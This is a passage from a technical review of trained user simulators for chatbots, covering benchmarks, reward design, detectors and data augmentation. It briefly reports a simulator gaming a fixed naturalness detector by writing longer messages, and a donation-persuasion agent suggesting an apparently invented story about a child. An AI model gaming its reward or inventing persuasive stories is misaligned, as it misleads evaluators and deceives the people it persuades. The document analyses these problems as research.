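Whether training starts from a base model or an instruction-tuned one may matter less than Naous and colleagues' results suggest. Suh and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 4.22, close to the 4.06 they reached starting from the Llama base model. The comparison is loose, since the models differ in size and split text into tokens differently.

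### How the trained simulator behaves

Naous and colleagues also tested specific behaviours, comparing UserLM-8b with GPT-4o prompted to play a user:

| Test | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap between the user's words and the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending where the real user did (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
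| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Keeping the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to the intent | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

The overlap score is a rough test of whether a simulator reveals its intent gradually and in its own words. Instruction-tuned Llama models copied about a quarter of the intent's words in their first message. The F1 score for endings combines the share of the simulator's endings that were correct with the share of real endings it identified. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation, although it was prompted to stop when the intent was fulfilled.

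In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, such as the nickname of the monster that Beauty loved. The assistant then says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if it gives an answer, which GPT-4o did about 61 percent of the time. In the intent test, the assistant can't answer the simulator's question and suggests another topic. The simulator passes if it repeats its original request.

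The first four results are good evidence that training on real messages changes how a simulator writes and when it stops. The last two are harder to interpret because there are no figures for people. Some real users would guess at the answer or accept a change of subject, so a simulator that scores near 100 percent may be more rigid than real users. Both tests do show that UserLM-8b rarely slips back into the assistant's role, a common fault of prompted simulators.

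### Does a lower test score mean a more realistic user?

In the most quoted experiment, Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 65 maths and Python tasks in conversation, ten times each, with different simulators playing the user. It succeeded 74.6 percent of the time when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that realistic users are harder to help and that prompted simulators make assistants look better than they are.

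Another possibility is that UserLM-8b failed to say what the task was. The results for the two kinds of task support this:

| | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Task details revealed by GPT-4o as the user | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| Task details revealed by UserLM-8b | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Assistant's success with GPT-4o as the user | 85% | 70% |
| Assistant's success with UserLM-8b | 46% | 63% |

In the maths tasks, UserLM-8b left out almost a quarter of the details, and the assistant needed every one to solve the problem. In the coding tasks, the two simulators revealed about the same share of the details, and the assistant's success rate fell by only seven points. Judging from the overall averages, maths made up about three-tenths of the tasks but accounted for more than two-thirds of the overall drop in success.

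Even the seven points may not be entirely due to realism. In 45.5 percent of its coding conversations, UserLM-8b added demands that were not in the task, such as a name for the function or a ban on built-in functions. Its training intents were deliberately vague, so it probably learned to make up the specifics and kept doing so when the test gave it a complete task.

The researchers also restricted what UserLM-8b could write. They blocked the end marker, rejected messages that repeated earlier ones word for word, and discarded any message over 25 words. They added the length limit because longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem, which could make the assistant's job easier.

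The 17-point drop is weak evidence about how GPT-4o would do with real users. Real people also leave out details, but a person who wants an answer may notice that the assistant is solving the wrong problem and supply the missing number. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) treats lost task details as a fault of imitation-trained simulators and uses reinforcement learning to correct it in UserLM-2.0. UserLM-8b also scored low in a later comparison with human participants, although the behavioural tests still show that it writes more like real users.

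### Giving people and simulators the same questions

A better test gives people and the simulator the same task. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this with 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Participants answered maths, physics and moral-reasoning questions with the help of either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They received a small bonus for each correct answer and could not paste the question into the chat. The data set contains 7,336 conversations, each ending with the answer the person chose. The researchers assigned the questions, so nobody has to guess afterwards what each user wanted.

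These conversations confirm that people leave out details. On elementary maths, GPT-4o alone was right 99 percent of the time, but people working with it were right about 91 percent of the time. On high-school maths, the figures were 85 percent and about 72 percent. When people got a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always solved alone, they had often asked it a related but different question, sometimes without information the problem needed. These drops of 8 to 13 points are much smaller than the 39-point drop with UserLM-8b in maths. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different questions and baselines, but it is another reason to think that UserLM-8b makes the task harder than real people do.

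The ChatBench simulator is fine-tuned from GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model. It reads the exam question and writes an opening message. After each reply, it either writes another message or gives a final answer. As with UserLM-8b, a conversation with $k$ user messages gives $k+1$ training examples, but here the last one trains the model to give the same answer as the person, right or wrong. The researchers fine-tuned the simulator on conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159.

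For each test question, they compared how often simulated users and real users got the right answer. The table shows the correlation across questions:

| Method of predicting people's accuracy | With GPT-4o as assistant | With Llama 3.1 8B as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| No simulator: the assistant answers the question alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |

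Fine-tuning clearly improved the simulator. Before it, the simulated users made too few mistakes and reached perfect scores on far more questions than people did. The last row gives a more demanding comparison, in which the question is pasted into the assistant with no user. This predicted people's accuracy better than the untrained simulator did and, for Llama 3.1 8B, almost as well as the trained one. The trained simulator had a lower average error in both cases, at 15 and 17 percentage points against 20 for the assistant alone.

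The test also favours the simulator because it learned from conversations between the same group of participants and the same two assistants, about the same subjects. The results don't show how well it would predict people's success with a new assistant, which is the usual reason for wanting a simulator.

### Profiles in place of intents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Know You First and Be You Better*, built USP (User Simulator with Implicit Profiles), which learns from a description of the person as well as the goal. GPT-4o read each of about 95,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted what it could about the user, including age, occupation, goals, task details, personality and writing style. It then turned these attributes into a one-paragraph profile. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the users' turns with the same loss as above, but with the profile in place of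 $g$.

In testing, USP recreated whole conversations with GPT-4o as the assistant. Its user messages scored 66 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 100 means identical in meaning. GPT-4o scored 49 when it played the user with the same profiles, and a simulator trained on the same conversations without profiles scored 43. The improvement therefore required both the profiles and the training. However, some of the similarity is to be expected, because each profile contains task details from the conversation that USP has to recreate.

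A second stage of training used reinforcement learning. After USP held a conversation, another model inferred a profile from it, and USP received a higher reward the closer the inferred profile was to the original. An AI-text detector contributed a fifth of the reward, to discourage unnatural messages that merely recited the profile. This stage raised stylistic similarity from 40 to 46 but left similarity in meaning about the same. Human evaluators judged the full USP more authentic than prompted GPT-4o in 74 percent of comparisons and less authentic in 13 percent. They preferred the full USP only slightly more often than the version without the second stage, by 37 to 31 percent.

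Naous and colleagues found that USP stayed in its role even better than UserLM-8b but was much worse at predicting real users' words and at ending conversations. They gave USP short intents rather than the full profiles it was trained on, which may explain part of the difference.

### What imitation cannot learn from logs

For both USP's profiles and UserLM-8b's intents, a model generates the text from the whole conversation, including the old assistant's replies. *Controllable User Simulation* shows how this can mislead a test. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two products. Customers buy the first 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time. The old assistant chose between them at random, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. A developer labels each conversation "bought" or "left" and trains a simulator to follow the label.

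A new assistant then always recommends the better product, which would raise real sales to 80 percent. But if the developer assigns the labels at the rate found in the logs, half of the simulated customers still buy, because the label already determines what they will do, so the simulation doesn't show the improvement. The paper calls this look-ahead bias.

A vague intent contains less of this information than an outcome label, but may still contain some. In the Allertine conversation, the assistant's second answer mentioned cravings for sugary food, and the person's next question was about cutting out sugar. The assistant may well have prompted that question, yet the intent includes losing weight as something the person wanted from the start. A simulator with this intent might ask about losing weight even when talking to a different assistant that never mentioned sugar.

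The bias also makes simulated conversations too long. Real WildChat conversations with more than one turn averaged 4.3 user turns, but a simulator trained on summaries of the whole conversation averaged 7.4 because it kept going until it had covered everything in the summary. Google's researchers also trained a version that writes a note on the user's current mood and aim before each message, based only on the conversation so far. It averaged 4.8 turns. But it refined an earlier request in only 30 percent of conversations, compared with 29 percent for the simulator trained on summaries and 48 percent for real people. A simulator trained with no label reached only 32 percent, so look-ahead bias can't fully explain the gap.

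A simulator trained by imitation also learns little about how to react to replies unlike those in the logs. Suh and colleagues, for example, trained on WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from between April 2023 and May 2024. In the Google experiments, a conventionally trained simulator wrote 25 words per message to an unfamiliar and very terse shopping assistant, while real shoppers wrote 12. Adding the turn-by-turn notes and showing the simulator the assistant's instructions removed the difference, but a developer testing someone else's product may not have those instructions.

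A trained simulator may fail by repeating its previous message. Suh and colleagues detect this and sample again with more randomness, which removes the repetition but doesn't train the simulator to produce what a person would have said.

The loss function gives every token the same weight, so failing to predict the one number that a maths problem depends on raises the loss about as much as failing to predict an equally surprising typo. It also doesn't measure whether, by the end of the conversation, the user has told the assistant everything it needed to know.

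## Improving trained simulators with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a developer score a simulator's finished conversations instead of its individual tokens. The reward is hard to write because a simulator trained against a flawed reward learns to exploit the flaw.

The simulators described so far tend either to sound unlike real users or to leave out more of what real users say. Gul and colleagues tested them on 2,000 intents from WildChat. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play the user, raised 80 percent of the points the real users had raised, but only 10 percent of its conversations passed as human. Half of UserLM-8b's conversations passed, but it raised 64 percent of the points, and almost a third of its messages had nothing to do with the task.

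### The UserLM-2.0 reward

UserLM-2.0 began as an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on real users' turns, using only conversations with at least two of them. They then had it talk to an assistant, Qwen3.5 9B, about 10,000 further intents. It made eight attempts at each, with up to six user turns per attempt, and GRPO turned the rewards into weight changes. The reward for a conversation is

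$$r = r_{quality} \times (r_{coverage} + r_{naturalness} + r_{termination}).$$

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies out its intent, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's side, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's sub-goals that come up in the conversation, as judged by an LLM. Naturalness is 1 if a separate detector model gives a probability above one half that a real person wrote the messages, and 0 otherwise. Termination is +0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after covering every sub-goal, −0.2 if it ends too early and 0 if it never ends.

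The simulator gets a vaguer intent than the coverage judge does. For example, the simulator's intent might be to plan a weekend in Lisbon, while the judge has a list of four sub-goals: finding sights, getting around, choosing restaurants and estimating the cost. A simulator with this list could get full coverage by paraphrasing it in one message. Without the list, it has to work out what someone planning such a weekend would ask.

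In one invented conversation, the simulated user asks about sights, trams and restaurants in three short messages, then leaves without asking about the cost. The detector gives it a 70 percent chance of being real. In another, the simulated user asks about all four things in one long, tidy message and leaves after the answer. The detector gives it a 10 percent chance. The rewards are

$$r_1 = 1 \times (0.75 + 1 - 0.2) = 1.55, \qquad r_2 = 1 \times (1 + 0 + 0.2) = 1.2.$$

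Training therefore favours the first conversation. If the user in that conversation had asked about the cost before leaving, the reward would have been 0.65 higher, at 2.2. Coverage would account for only 0.25 of that increase, and ending at the right time for the other 0.4. If the user had sent the same message twice, the reward would have been 0.

As a side effect, the reward's termination term penalises a simulator for giving up on an unhelpful assistant, which real people sometimes do.

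A bigger limitation is that the reward doesn't depend on what the assistant wrote, so it can't check whether the simulator's messages are sensible responses. The simulator does read the assistant's replies as it writes, but the detector reads only the user's messages and the vague intent, and the judges for coverage and quality also read only the user's side. The researchers left the assistant's turns out of the detector's input because the assistants in the real and simulated conversations wrote so differently that a detector could separate the two perfectly.

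### Retraining the detector

Gul and colleagues first tried a detector that they trained once and did not update. Within 75 training steps, the simulator learned to get the full naturalness reward by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Other detectors did not rate these conversations as natural.

Their solution comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes while another learns to spot them. Every 25 steps, they retrain the detector on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of this training data comes from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so the simulator can't go back to an earlier way of fooling the detector.

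They also tried using an LLM judge for naturalness, either to rate each conversation from 1 to 5 or to pick the real conversation from a pair:

| Naturalness reward used in training | Conversations that pass as human | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed detector | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| LLM judge, picking from a pair | 24.5% | 7.0% |
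| Detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

A poor naturalness reward was worse than none. The simulators trained with LLM judges ended up writing as many as 400 words per message.

This doesn't rule out LLM judges. The judge in these experiments was a 9-billion-parameter model that could pick the real conversation only 71 percent of the time, so the simulator was trained against a weak judge. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) had more success with an LLM judge that rewards replies it can't tell from the real user's. The resulting simulator scored higher for human-likeness than both a simulator trained by imitation alone and one rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. Those scores came from an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the researchers also asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply from pairs.

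### What counts as a valid conversation

Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80 percent of the sub-goals and passes as human. The best earlier simulator was the 14-billion-parameter model that Suh and colleagues trained on WildChat.

| Simulator | Sub-goals covered | Passes as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
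| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for a little over half of the main reported improvement, from 14.1 to 46.2 percent, because the researchers' own imitation-trained model had already reached 27.8 percent. Longer tasks are still difficult, and only 12.6 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid when the task had seven sub-goals.

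The rule for passing as human is generous. There are three detectors, and a conversation passes if any one of them gives it a score of at least 0.5. The strictest is a detector trained specifically on the output of the simulator under test. Another is trained on the output of all the simulators, and the last is Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Their average scores, where 100 means certainly real, moved in different directions:

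| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on this simulator | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Trained on all simulators | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

Reinforcement learning made UserLM-2.0 easier to recognise for both detectors that had learned from its output. Its conversations scored an average of 9.4 on the strictest detector, so at most about 19 percent of them can have scored 50 or more. If passing that detector were compulsory, no more than that share could count as valid. The simulator has certainly become better at raising the user's sub-goals and ending at the right time, but the evidence that it has become more natural is weak.

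The coverage score is also limited, because the researchers removed specific details from the sub-goals so that a simulator could infer the sub-goals from the vague intent. A high score shows that the simulator raises the topics a real user would, but not that it would pass on every number in a maths problem, which UserLM-8b failed to do.

A third of the simulator's messages only repeat information it has already given, the same share as for real users, compared with 36 to 57 percent for prompted models. It is still wordier than real users, at 59 words per sub-goal against 34. All of these results come from detectors and LLM judges, and no people rated the conversations.

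### Modelling what the user thinks

Another approach is to have the simulator work out the user's state of mind before it writes. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulators trained by imitation copy a person's emojis and favourite words but often express the opposite opinion. Rewarding the whole reply for agreeing with the real one also gives an unclear signal. Suppose a person responds to news of a wildfire with sympathy for the victims, opposition to a policy and sarcasm. A simulated reply that matches only the sympathy and another that matches only the sarcasm may receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate what to change in either.

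HumanLM therefore trains the model on six elements of the user's state separately: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. In each training batch, the model describes one of these elements, for example "disagrees with the policy". An LLM judge compares several such descriptions and scores how well each fits the reply the person actually wrote. The model also writes full replies, which the judge scores for overall agreement with the real one. In use, the model reasons about the user's state before writing a reply.

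An LLM judge scored how well HumanLM's replies agreed with real ones in six collections, including news comments, book reviews and emails. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 with this judge, which came from a different company than the judge used in training. Its average gain over the best alternative was 16 percent. The gain was smallest in conversations with AI assistants, where HumanLM scored 6.08, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the reply scored 5.83, and UserLM-8b scored 2.47.

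In a further test of HumanLM, 111 participants each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then rated how similar three simulated replies were to their own. Participants rated HumanLM's reply the most similar 41 percent of the time, against 31 and 28 percent for the other two models. This is better evidence than a judge's score, since only the participants knew what they had meant. But the test covered opinions on Reddit posts, and someone asking an assistant to fix a spreadsheet may not express much of a stance.

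HumanLM's descriptions of mental states only have to fit what the person wrote, and nobody asked the person whether they were true. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected people's thoughts from the people themselves. Its 1,058 participants worked with an assistant on two tasks of their own choosing, for up to ten minutes each. While chatting, they privately noted why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. This produced 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations.

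In one example, a person sends a routine-looking request for help preparing for a trip, but the note describes the worries of an inexperienced international traveller. The assistant replies with a standard checklist. The person is disappointed that it is generic and ignores the conference they are travelling for, but their next message only asks for a structured breakdown, so an ordinary log would not show the disappointment.

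Frontier models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. When Jin and colleagues supplied the real notes, predictions of the user's behaviour improved by a relative 42 percent. The notes therefore contain useful information, but a simulator would have to invent its own. Stopping to explain each message may also change what a person writes next.

### Simulators that rate the assistant

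Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, use hidden thoughts for a more practical purpose: to have the simulated user rate each answer. Before each message after the first, their simulator writes a private record with five parts:

- a thought in the first person
- a rating from 1 to 5
- whether the assistant followed the instruction
- whether the user's reaction is criticism, praise or neutral
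- a few words summarising any criticism or praise

In one conversation, the assistant misunderstands a request about a browser extension. The record contains a rating of 2 and the summary "Misunderstood my setup", but the user writes only "try something different".

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 238,636 of these records for real WildChat conversations, and the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemma 3 models to produce both the record and the user's next message. The ratings can then serve as rewards when an assistant learns from the simulator. Only 14 percent of the records contained criticism and about 1 percent contained praise, so most of the users' messages gave no direct verdict.

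For the 12-billion-parameter model, adding the records lowered perplexity on real users' messages from 3.33 to 3.13 and made its writing statistically closer to theirs. But at every model size, plain fine-tuning scored slightly higher on a test of whether the simulator criticises the assistant when a real user would. A prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher still, but Gemini had also written the reference records and judged the results.

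A fairer check used 909 conversations from SimulatorArena, each rated by the real person who took part in it. The trained 12-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, compared with 0.30 for a prompted model of the same size. The improvement was largest for document writing and almost zero for maths tutoring. Even with a correlation of 0.40, the simulator's rating of any single conversation is unreliable.

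Using the simulator's ratings removes the need for a separate judge, which cut the computation for training the assistant by more than half. Gemini judged that the resulting assistant met 41.4 percent of the requirements on a set of test tasks, compared with 41.1 percent when an external judge supplied the reward and 28.8 percent before training. Ratings from a prompted simulator brought the assistant to 40.5 percent, so the saving in computation is a clearer benefit than any gain in quality.

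### Matching the course of a whole conversation

A simulator can write a convincing message at every turn and still reach a decision that the real customer would not have made. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses sales conversations between customers and merchants on a mobile app. A conversation counts as a conversion if the customer leaves their contact details. At each turn, the simulator writes a short rationale, a score for the customer's current intent and a message. Claude 4.5 Sonnet supplied the rationales and scores for the real conversations.

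After fine-tuning on these conversations, the simulator talks to a fixed assistant and receives a reward for ending at the same intent score as the real customer. A second reward compares how the scores developed. Suppose the real scores are 2, 2, 3, 4 and the simulated ones are 2, 3, 4. A turn-by-turn comparison would count errors, although the simulated scores rise in the same way, just one turn sooner. Dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition, allows one turn to match several neighbouring turns as long as the order stays the same. The simulated 2 therefore matches both real 2s, and the total difference $D$ is 0.

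With $T$ real turns and $T^*$ simulated ones, the reward for the path is

$$R_{traj} = \eta \exp\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|T^* - T|}{T}\right].$$

The factor $\eta$ is at most 1 and lowers the reward if the scores hardly change. With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ all set to 1 for illustration, the faster customer gets a reward of $e^{-0.25}$, or 0.78. A customer with scores of 4, 4, 4 also ends at the right score, but $D$ is 5 and the reward falls to 0.22, before any reduction for the unchanging scores. The same alignment shows where a conversation's scores depart from the real ones. If they depart from a given turn onward, training reinforces that turn less in a good rollout and suppresses it more in a bad one.

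In the test conversations, 51 percent of the real customers converted. Customers simulated by the 7-billion-parameter TRACER model converted 50.5 percent of the time, while the rates for prompted models ranged from 6 to 80 percent. TRACER was also 79 percent accurate at predicting whether a particular customer would convert, compared with 57 percent for HumanLM, which was trained on the same data.

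Fine-tuning alone gave 58 percent accuracy, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 79.0 percent. Removing only the path reward lowered accuracy to 77.4 percent, so most of the gain came from the rest of the reinforcement learning. The simulator starts with a profile that includes the customer's personality and initial intent. If those descriptions drew on the later conversation, look-ahead bias could explain some of the accuracy.

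TRACER also has the strongest evidence from human judges. Annotators compared a real and a simulated conversation for each of 500 customers and picked the real one 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They were right 62 percent of the time for the version without reinforcement learning and over 98 percent for general prompted models. However, people may miss patterns that a trained detector would find, and Chen and colleagues did not run a test like the strictest one used on UserLM-2.0.

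A simpler method is to control which topic comes next. For financial sales calls, *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) counts how often real customers moved between nine groups of topics and has the simulator sample its next topic from those frequencies. This resembles the probability tables of 1997, except that a language model writes the words. The simulator is then rewarded for messages that fit the customer's assigned profile, and an LLM judge scores how natural they sound.

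### Better descriptions of individual users

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* keeps the simulator fixed and improves the user description it is given, whereas the previous methods all change the simulator. Each description has separate parts for the task and the person's behaviour, so a developer can simulate the same person with a new task.

A description of a user may read well but leave out something important, which becomes clear only when a simulator uses it. To find such omissions, a model writes a description of a real user, a simulator generates a conversation from it, and an LLM judge identifies how that conversation differs from the original one. The model revises the description using this feedback and is then trained to write the improved version directly. The trained model, UserRepGen-4B, writes fewer general labels such as "goal-oriented" and more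 usable instructions, for example that the user adds constraints one at a time.

On 700 conversations, simulations based on its descriptions scored 4.95 out of 10 for fidelity to the original user, compared with 3.90 for descriptions by GPT-5.5 and 3.41 for those by the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning with GRPO reached only 3.57. The researchers suggest this was because a single score doesn't identify what a description left out, and because the scores within a group were often too similar for GRPO to learn much from.

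These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because each description comes from the conversation that the simulator then has to recreate. A harder version of the same task used 147 ThoughtTrace participants with at least two conversations each, and took the behaviour description from either a different conversation by the same person or a stranger's conversation. Even a stranger's description improved fidelity compared with no description, probably because it steered the simulator away from writing like an assistant. With the trained description writers, a description from the same person's other conversation improved fidelity modestly more than a stranger's.

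GPT-5.4 mini played both the user and the assistant in these tests and judged the results. The researchers checked its judgements in a study of human preferences, but people did not score the main results.

UserRepGen-4B's behaviour descriptions capture something specific to each person. Given one conversation and four candidates, GPT-5.4 mini picked the candidate from the same person 51 percent of the time using the descriptions and 44 percent of the time using the full text. Guessing would give 25 percent. The researchers note that the descriptions are also a privacy risk, since they could help someone link a person's anonymous conversations.

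## Using simulated users to extend logged trajectories for fine-tuning

A developer can estimate what a different reply would have achieved in a logged conversation by substituting it for the original and having a simulated user continue from there. Repeating this across a fixed set of logs produces a much larger training set, but every new outcome depends on the simulator.

### The general procedure

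Suppose an invented computer shop has logs of its assistant offering customers a protection plan. In one conversation the assistant wrote that most people add the plan and asked to put it through, and the customer declined. To extend this conversation, the developer

1. chooses a turn at which to branch, here the offer
2. replaces the assistant's message, for example with a question about whether the customer travels with the laptop
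3. has the simulator answer, and lets it talk to an assistant model until the conversation ends
4. scores the result, for example 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise
5. discards conversations that are broken or implausible
6. fine-tunes the assistant on the remaining conversations, usually together with the original logs.

If $h_t$ is the conversation before the branch and $a'_t$ the new message, the new trajectory is

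$$(h_t,\; a'_t,\; \hat u_{t+1},\; \hat a_{t+1},\; \dots,\; \hat r).$$

Only $h_t$ comes from the log. A model produced everything after it, usually including the reward $\hat r$.

With three branch points per conversation, two new messages at each point and two continuations of each message, 1,000 logged conversations yield 12,000 new ones, but these still start from only 1,000 real openings. All branches of one conversation should go on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the test set will contain near-copies of training examples.

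Supervised fine-tuning trains the assistant to imitate the high-scoring new conversations. DPO can train on pairs made up of a better and a worse branch from the same point. Offline reinforcement learning uses the failures as well as the successes, without holding any further conversations during training.

The simplest method adds turns to the end of a logged conversation and leaves the recorded turns unchanged. *KAUCUS* (Dhole, 2024) trained a simulator on human turns from two public collections, then had it continue each of 8,000 logged conversations with an assistant for ten more turns. Assistants fine-tuned on the extended conversations scored higher on helpfulness, as measured by models that predict human preferences. The added turns provide more replies to imitate, but an existing assistant wrote those replies, so they don't show what a better one would have said.

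### Imagined conversations

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, generated conversations without logs, using only a description of the task, such as being a travel agent who recommends activities from a list of 18. GPT-3.5 first writes a set of personas, then whole conversations, each with a given persona and an instruction that the agent should succeed or fail. Finally, it revises conversations in which the traveller reveals their preferences too early or ends in a mood that doesn't match the outcome.

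The researchers used these conversations to train GPT-2, a far smaller model, by offline reinforcement learning. The training estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected final reward after reply $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$, the value of the best reply available there. The new policy reweights a language model according to the difference:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{LM}(a\mid s)\, e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

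The actual calculation works on single tokens, but the idea is the same. Unlike imitation, this kind of training can combine parts of different conversations. Suppose that in one conversation the agent asks about money and learns that the traveller has little, but then recommends an expensive spa. In another, it recommends a cheap walking tour to a traveller on a budget, who is pleased with it. The agent can learn to ask about money and then recommend the tour, although no single conversation contains both steps.

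Twelve people talked to the trained agent and to GPT-3.5, a larger model prompted to do the same job. On a five-point scale, their satisfaction was 4.2 with the trained agent and 2.4 with GPT-3.5 when the task was teaching a concept, and 4.1 and 3.5 when it was planning a trip. GPT-3.5 tended to ask a long list of questions at once, while the trained agent asked them one at a time.

Participants also rated conversations in which the researchers played difficult users. In the teaching task, the agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 3.7 for satisfaction, while one that imitated all the imagined conversations scored 1.8 and one that imitated only the successful ones scored 1.6. The researchers chose these situations because the imagined data didn't cover them, so the gap in ordinary use may well be smaller.

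In tests with 50 travellers simulated by GPT-3.5, the trained agent eventually recommended the right activity 86 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a prompted GPT-3.5 agent. Hong and colleagues attribute the high scores to the simulated travellers saying plainly what they liked, whereas a real person may not be sure.

A weakness of the method is that GPT-3.5 has the outcome before it writes the conversation. The link between what the agent says and how the traveller reacts therefore reflects GPT-3.5's assumptions about what works. This resembles the look-ahead bias of simulators trained on outcome labels, except that here the data include no real travellers' reactions.

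### Hindsight regeneration

A year later, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) started from real conversations and changed individual replies in them. The conversations came from two collections. The first has 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. The second has 1,053 in which one person supports another through a problem such as stress at work. The method is based on the assumption that a language model can identify a better reply more easily when it is given the listener's reaction.

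It has four parts:

- The controller is GPT-3.5, prompted to read a finished conversation and name three places where the persuader or supporter could have done better, with a replacement for each. The software picks one of the three at random.
- The forward model writes the rest of the conversation, for both sides, after the replacement. The researchers fine-tuned it on the real conversations, because models without this fine-tuning wrote users who were too agreeable and too formal.
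- The reward model is a language model that scores the new conversation after seeing some real ones with their scores.
- Offline reinforcement learning then trains a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the original and new conversations together, five times as many as at the start.

Even the fine-tuned forward model tended to simulate an average user, so the researchers trained another copy on only the worst-scoring quarter of the conversations and occasionally used it to simulate people who were harder to persuade.

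Another risk is that an assistant rewarded only for donations could learn to invent stories. One of the controller's published suggestions is for the charity worker to mention a boy named Ahmad in Syria who can now go to school thanks to donors. The story appears to be made up.

Fifteen people tested the persuasion agents and could keep whatever they didn't donate. The researchers also ran 400 conversations per agent with donors simulated by GPT-3.5:

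| Agent | Average donation, people | Average donation, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 prompted with a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| Imitation of the best real conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Imitation of the best conversations in the extended set | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Offline reinforcement learning on imagined conversations | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Offline reinforcement learning on hindsight regenerations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

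People donated an average of five cents more with hindsight regeneration than with imagined conversations. The standard deviations of the donations were 75 and 62 cents, so this difference is too small to show that starting from real logs helped. With simulated donors, the difference was 21 cents. Hong and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the makeup of the simulated group, half of whom were unfriendly or sceptical. But GPT-3.5 both simulated the donors and wrote the replacement messages, which may have made the simulated donors unusually receptive to them.

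The support task gave somewhat better evidence. Fifteen people rated their negative emotion before and after each conversation. It fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale with the hindsight agent, compared with 1.4 for the agent trained to imitate the best conversations in the extended set and 1.1 for the agent trained to imitate the best real ones. They rated the hindsight agent's helpfulness at 4.2, against 3.4 for the next best agent. The group was still small, and all the ratings came from a single session.

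### Growing a few seeds into a data set

More recent methods often generate a whole new conversation instead of branching from a turn. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Simia. A language model reads one example trajectory, the list of tools and the policy. It then writes a new trajectory in a single call, including the customer's messages, the assistant's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. Simia turned about 5,000 seed trajectories for the airline and retail domains into 90,000 trajectories.

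Another model first checks that each seed is complete, logical and in the right format. After generation, a program repairs broken tool calls and discards trajectories that use nonexistent tools. But the tools have no underlying database, so their outputs only have to look plausible, and there is no final database to check exactly, as τ-bench does.

On the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 24 percent before fine-tuning, 36 percent after fine-tuning on the seed trajectories and 49 percent after fine-tuning on the extended set. The extended set's larger size explains only part of its advantage, because 5,000 new trajectories also worked better than the 5,000 seeds in a comparison on a similar Qwen model. GPT-5 and o4-mini generated the new trajectories, so the smaller model may have learned some of their skill at the task.

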